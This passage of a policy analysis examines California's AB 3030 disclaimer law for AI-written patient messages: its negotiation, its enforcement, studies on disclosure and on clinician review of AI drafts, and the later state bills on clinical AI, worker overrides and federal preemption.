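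Staff found, however, that neither California's draft privacy regulations nor a new federal rule on health software appeared to address this kind of disclosure to patients. They thought a state law was reasonable because California already regulates health facilities and professionals, but noted that federal rules might one day override it.

In April the case for a separate health rule was fairly weak, because almost any business could have followed the same instructions for labeling messages. The June amendments strengthened that case, because the final law depends on a distinction between clinical and administrative information and on review by someone who could lose a professional license. An equivalent reviewer would be hard to find in a shoe shop or a bank. But a general law could have covered health insurers and public chatbots, which AB 3030 mostly leaves out.

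Staff did not think these doubts were a reason to reject the bill. They warned against "paralysis by analysis" and argued that legislators should work through the problems of AI piece by piece instead of waiting for a perfect solution.

### What each side got

The hospitals and doctors gave up immunity that had been in a draft of the bill for only a few weeks. In return, they got a law they can often avoid by having a clinician check AI-written messages, which many of them already planned to do. They also avoided a criminal penalty and kept disclaimers off their bills and appointment reminders.

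The committee staffs got rid of the liability shield. The Privacy Committee's extension to letters, calls and video stayed in the bill, but only for clinical messages. The final law was more enforceable than the one Calderon had proposed, and the bill had no organized opposition by the time it reached the governor.

Patients gained a rule that licensing authorities can enforce, but they lost the label on messages that AI wrote and a human reviewed. There is a decent argument for that trade. Providers had little to gain from reviewing messages under the April 25 text, but the final law lets them omit the disclaimer if they do. A disclaimer only warns patients that a message may contain errors, whereas a competent review can catch them.

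## What has happened since the law took effect in 2025?

Regulators told providers about AB 3030 in early 2025, and no penalty or lawsuit under it seems to have become public by May 2026. Studies of AI-drafted messages give some reason to doubt that human review catches errors as reliably as the law assumes. The Legislature has since turned to the harder problem of how far clinicians may rely on AI when deciding on a patient's care.

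### Guidance, but no visible enforcement

CDPH, the state's public health department, sent providers a letter about the law on February 24, 2025, almost eight weeks after it took effect. CDPH's *All Facilities Letters Listing* shows that the letter went to hospitals, nursing facilities, hospices, correctional treatment centers and several kinds of clinics. So CDPH appears to think that nursing homes must comply, even though there are doubts about its power to fine them. It sent four other letters about recent laws the same day, including one on human milk, so this one looks like a routine notice.

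The Medical Board of California put a page about the law on its website, and in April 2025 *State Member Board Briefs* repeated the law's main rules to an audience of medical regulators. In 2026 the Medical Board mentioned the page in its analyses of a later AI bill, but gave no figures on complaints or discipline under AB 3030.

ClearPol's *California SNF AI Rules in Effect Since Jan 1, 2025* (2026), a compliance company's page for nursing homes, reports no public enforcement actions as of May 2026. AI Law Wiki lists no major lawsuit or constitutional challenge as of May 9. Neither describes a search of licensing records, so this is fairly weak evidence. If a clinic added a missing disclaimer after a complaint, there might be no public record of it, and AB 3030 doesn't require providers to report how many AI messages they send.

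ClearPol argues that the law matters even without penalties, because one family's complaint could lead CDPH to ask about AI messages during an inspection. It advises nursing homes to hold drafts in a queue until someone reviews them, and to record who reviewed each one and when. The company has a commercial interest in making the risk sound serious, but the advice is sensible.

### How lawyers and policy groups read the law

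Duane Morris says the disclaimer applies only to "unvetted communications." The firm also says the law is about a page long and passed with little publicity, as one of 18 generative AI laws Newsom signed in September 2024.

Wang, in the Future of Privacy Forum's *FPF Analysis of New Requirements for Generative AI Use by Healthcare Entities*, focuses more on the companies that make the software, and makes much the same point as Morgan Lewis, that AB 3030 may indirectly create obligations for developers. Suppose a hospital buys a system that can telephone patients about their test results. The hospital needs the system to speak the disclaimer or, if it prefers human review, to hold each script until a nurse approves it. A developer that offers neither feature will struggle to sell the system in California. The burden is probably modest, since a fixed notice is easy to program, but a review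 queue with reliable records takes more work.

Wang also praises the law for helping patients avoid "doom loops," presumably exchanges with software that never lead to a person. The instructions for contacting a human should help if staff respond to the patients who use them.

### Does telling patients help them?

The most relevant study is a survey by Cavalier and colleagues (2025), *Ethics in Patient Preferences for Artificial Intelligence–Drafted Responses to Electronic Messages*. More than 1,400 members of a patient panel at Duke University's health system read replies to hypothetical portal messages. AI wrote some of the replies and humans wrote the others, and the researchers varied what they told respondents about the author. Respondents were slightly more satisfied with the AI replies, by about 0.3 points on a five-point scale. Telling them that AI had written a reply lowered their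 satisfaction by about 0.1 points.

This is mildly good news for Calderon. A disclaimer seems to reduce patients' goodwill toward providers slightly, but far too little to suggest that they would leave a clinic over it. However, the respondents had volunteered for a panel at one health system and were rating replies to invented questions. Someone waiting for a real biopsy result may react differently.

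The survey also measured satisfaction, which is a poor guide to whether disclosure makes patients safer, because a patient could be satisfied with a friendly reply that gives the wrong dose. In 2024, legislative staff had hoped that the disclaimer would make patients appropriately skeptical. To test that, researchers would have to put errors in some messages and see whether patients who saw a disclaimer noticed more of them or called the clinic more often.

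### Does human review catch errors?

The human-review exemption is a good trade for patients if reviewers catch most of the errors, and a bad one if they don't.

In *Opportunities and risks of artificial intelligence in patient portal messaging in primary care*, Biro and colleagues (2025) gave 20 primary care doctors a simulated inbox with AI-drafted replies, four of which contained planted errors. The doctors missed about two-thirds of the errors and sent between 35% and 45% of the flawed drafts without editing them.

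These results raise concerns about the exemption. If the doctors had been writing to real patients in California, the law would probably have treated all of their replies as reviewed, so the patients would have received the errors without a disclaimer. Suppose a clinic sends 3,000 AI-drafted replies a month, 2% of them contain a significant error, and its reviewers also miss two-thirds of those errors. Each month, 40 patients would then receive a message with a significant error and not be told that AI was involved.

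The study included only twenty doctors, though, and they had less reason to be careful in a simulation than with real patients. A doctor who knows the patient might also spot a mistake that looks plausible to a stranger. The study is some evidence against careless review, but it doesn't show that unreviewed messages with a disclaimer would be safer, because even poor reviewers catch some errors.

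Assemblymember Mia Bonta, who chaired the Assembly Health Committee, made a related point in 2026 while arguing for her own AI bill. In a statement that the Medical Board of California quotes, she cites a 2023 study in which clinicians' diagnostic accuracy fell from 73% to 62% when they had help from a systematically biased AI model. She concluded that keeping a human in the loop is "not a panacea." Diagnosing a patient differs from checking a draft letter, but both require the clinician to notice when a confident suggestion is wrong.

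The UC San Diego pilot that Calderon cited to senators offers some reassurance that doctors read the drafts. Tai-Seale and colleagues (2024), in *AI-Generated Draft Replies Integrated Into Health Records and Physicians' Electronic Communication*, found that physicians with access to AI drafts spent about 22% longer reading messages and that their replies were about 18% longer, but they didn't spend measurably less time replying. The study didn't count errors, so it can't show whether the extra reading made the replies safer. A busy clinic that bought the software to save time may also be tempted to make up for the missing savings by reviewing drafts less carefully.

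All of these studies used models that are now well out of date. Current models probably make fewer mistakes, but that doesn't necessarily make review more reliable. A doctor who has approved 500 good drafts in a row may well read the next one less closely.

### The May 2025 hearing

On May 28, 2025, the California Assembly's health and privacy committees held a joint hearing on generative AI in health care. The agenda, *Generative Artificial Intelligence in Health Care* (2025), lists a patient advocate and speakers from hospitals, technology companies, universities, the nurses' union and the state medical association.

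According to the CalMatters transcript, the two chairs didn't mention AB 3030 in their opening remarks, and neither did the hospitals' representatives in their testimony. The representatives talked mainly about tools for clinicians. Craig Kwiatkowski of Cedars-Sinai described software that listens to a visit and writes the doctor's note, which he said had cut the time spent on notes by 10% to 20%. Daniel Yang of Kaiser Permanente said Kaiser had given a similar tool to more than 25,000 doctors, who review and edit each draft before signing it. Patients consent to the recording first.

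Yang also described a predictive system that identifies hospital patients likely to deteriorate within 12 hours. Kaiser estimates that it saves 500 lives a year in Northern California. Yang told legislators that the only way to eliminate the risks of AI would be never to use it.

AB 3030 hardly applies to these tools, because a doctor's note isn't normally a message to the patient and an alert about a deteriorating patient goes to the staff. If Kaiser's estimate is roughly right, some of the largest benefits of medical AI come from systems whose output patients never see. Some of the risks also come from these systems, and the later bills dealt mostly with those risks.

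### Four later bills

| Bill | Subject | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| AB 489 | AI that poses as a licensed health professional | Signed October 2025 |
| SB 503 | Bias in AI that supports clinical decisions | Signed September 30, 2026 |
| AB 1979 | Clinicians' independent judgment; privacy of health chatbots | Signed September 30, 2026 |
| AB 2575 | Protection for workers who override AI; liability | Vetoed September 30, 2026 |

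AB 489, also by Bonta, is the closest to AB 3030 in purpose. It prohibits developers and providers from using titles or phrases that falsely imply that a licensed human is giving the advice, and it covers public chatbots that AB 3030 leaves out. AB 3030 requires some providers to disclose their use of AI, but under AB 489 a chatbot could still give medical advice without a disclaimer, as long as nothing about it suggested a licensed professional.

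In 2025, Newsom also signed SB 243, which requires companies to tell users that AI companions aren't real, according to Tech Policy Press' *What Tech Bills California Governor Newsom Signed or Vetoed in 2025*. Disclosure requirements have remained popular with California legislators, though there is no evidence that they copied the idea from AB 3030.

SB 503, by Senator Akilah Weber Pierson, addresses bias, which worried committee staff in 2024 and which a disclaimer could do little about. The bill grew partly out of the work of California's reparations task force, according to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 503* (2025). It covers "clinical decision support systems," meaning AI that produces predictions, recommendations or similar output to help with diagnosis, treatment or the timing of care.

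Under the final text in GovBuddy's *SB 503* (2026), developers must make reasonable efforts to identify systems with a foreseeable risk of biased effects and to reduce that risk. They must also give providers a summary of the training data, including how well it represents different groups, if that information exists. Providers must monitor the systems they use.

The bill stalled in September 2025, when the Assembly put it on its inactive file. Hospitals would support the bill only if it was amended, and California Hospital Association's *SB 503 (Weber Pierson, D-San Diego)* argued that federal law already required what the bill asked of providers. The telehealth lobby had supported AB 3030, but ATA Action (2026) asked Newsom to veto this bill. The Assembly passed it 70–1 in August 2026, and the Senate accepted the Assembly's changes 39–0.

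### AB 1979 and the limits of a disclaimer

Bonta carried AB 1979 for its sponsor, the California Nurses Association. Its first versions were much stricter than the law Newsom signed. An early draft would have banned AI that replaced a professional's judgment. After heavy opposition, Bonta amended it in April 2026 so that no clinical decision could rest solely on an AI system's output. The Medical Board of California noted that the amended bill counted educating patients about their health problems as a clinical decision, even after they had left the hospital. That would have overlapped a good deal with AB 3030, since many AI messages to patients provide this kind of education.

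Hospitals, insurers, business groups and Epic, which makes the MyChart portal, opposed AB 1979 or wanted amendments. The final law requires providers to take only "reasonable steps" to ensure that professionals can still exercise independent judgment when they use AI. The California Hospital Association's bill tracker, *AB 1979 (Bonta, D-Alameda)* (2026), shows that the hospitals ended up neutral, as they had on AB 3030.

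AB 1979 kept one firm rule, its ban on AI independently performing licensed clinical functions. This changes what a provider can achieve with a disclaimer. Consider three messages that nobody reviews:

- A notice that a new test result is in the portal probably needs no disclaimer, and AB 1979 expressly allows such notices.
- An explanation of what the result means needs a disclaimer under AB 3030. Whether AB 1979 permits it depends on how much professional judgment the explanation involves.
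- An instruction to double the dose of a drug most likely violates AB 1979 even with a disclaimer, because changing a prescription requires a license.

The second case will probably cause the most trouble. "Your cholesterol is above the usual range" sounds like information, but "this is nothing to worry about" sounds more like a medical judgment, and a language model can easily write both in the same paragraph.

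AB 1979 takes its definitions of AI and generative AI from AB 3030, so Calderon's law now has a small role beyond patient messages. AB 1979 doesn't change the disclaimer, though GovBuddy's summary wrongly lists it among that bill's own requirements. AB 1979 and SB 503 should take effect on January 1, 2027, the usual date for California laws signed the year before.

### AB 2575 and the right to disagree with AI

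Assemblymember Liz Ortega's AB 2575, which the nurses also sponsored, addressed cases where a health worker thinks the AI is wrong. Similar to AB 3030 but for staff, early versions would have required providers to give clinicians information about the AI they used, including a notice that they could override it. Drafts published by CalMatters (2026) show that later versions required this information only on request. The final bill dropped the requirement.

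The final text of AB 2575 had two main parts. The first would have barred employers from retaliating against a worker solely for overriding or relying on an AI system. The second would have prevented a developer or hospital sued over a harmful AI system from escaping liability by arguing that a clinician's failure to override it really caused the harm.

The nurses argued that workers often can't check these tools. Carmen Comsti of the nurses' union said that "we don't know how these decisions are being made," according to Capitol Weekly's *AB 2575 rage against the machine*. The hospitals replied that clinicians already had full authority over care. The California Hospital Association said in *Urge Senators to Oppose Assembly Bill 2575* (2026) that the bill would set back useful technology and undermine patient safety.

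The hospitals also objected that they couldn't have acted against a worker who overrode the AI even if a patient was harmed, which is an overstatement. They couldn't have punished a worker just for overriding the AI, but they could have disciplined a nurse whose override was incompetent, because workers would still have had to meet the normal standard of care.

The Senate first rejected the bill on August 28, when the 18–10 vote fell short of the 21 votes needed to pass a bill in the 40-member chamber. LegiScan's *CA AB2575* (2026) marks that vote as a pass, but its history of the bill records that the Senate "refused passage." Senators then agreed 40–0 to reconsider the bill and passed it on August 31. The Assembly approved the final version 51–16 the same day.

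Newsom vetoed the bill on September 30. He objected that the Labor Commissioner, who enforces employment law, would have to decide questions about clinical standards, according to Nonalgorithmic's *California kept clinical judgment in the law* (2026), an article by Azra Bihorac. The bill's drafters had tried to avoid this by stating that the commissioner need not rule on whether a worker met those standards. But if a hospital said it had fired a nurse for bad care and not for overriding the AI, the commissioner probably could not have avoided the question entirely.

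Bihorac notes that Newsom's message didn't discuss AB 2575's liability provision. That provision could have mattered for AB 3030's human-review exemption. If a nurse approves an AI draft that wrongly tells a patient to wait a week, the software's developer may blame the nurse for missing the error, and under current law it can try to use her mistake to escape liability altogether. AB 2575 would have barred that defense, at least if the drafting tool counted as a clinical decision support system.

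National Nurses United said in a release carried by Targeted News Service that the veto gave hospitals "a green light to discipline nurses" who override unsafe AI. This is also too strong, since AB 1979 will require hospitals to take steps to protect independent judgment, although it gives nurses no specific way to complain about retaliation. Overall, organized labor did well that day. *On AI, Newsom gives labor most of what it demanded* (Johnson, 2026) reports that Newsom signed seven of the nine AI bills that unions had prioritized, and that both of the vetoed bills concerned health care workers.

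### Could federal law override AB 3030?

The ten-year moratorium that Calderon and other legislators opposed in May 2025 never became law. The U.S. Senate removed it from the budget bill on July 1, 2025, by a vote of 99–1.

President Trump tried another approach that December, directing the Justice Department by executive order to challenge state AI laws in court. In the order, he particularly criticized laws that might force companies to disclose information in violation of the First Amendment. AB 3030 compels speech, so it could be a target, but that seems unlikely because the disclaimer is short and factual, and courts have often allowed states to require such notices from businesses.

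An executive order can't repeal a state law by itself, and there is no clear sign that any federal measure has displaced AB 3030. The official summaries of SB 503 and AB 1979, both signed on September 30, 2026, still describe AB 3030's disclaimer requirement as existing law.
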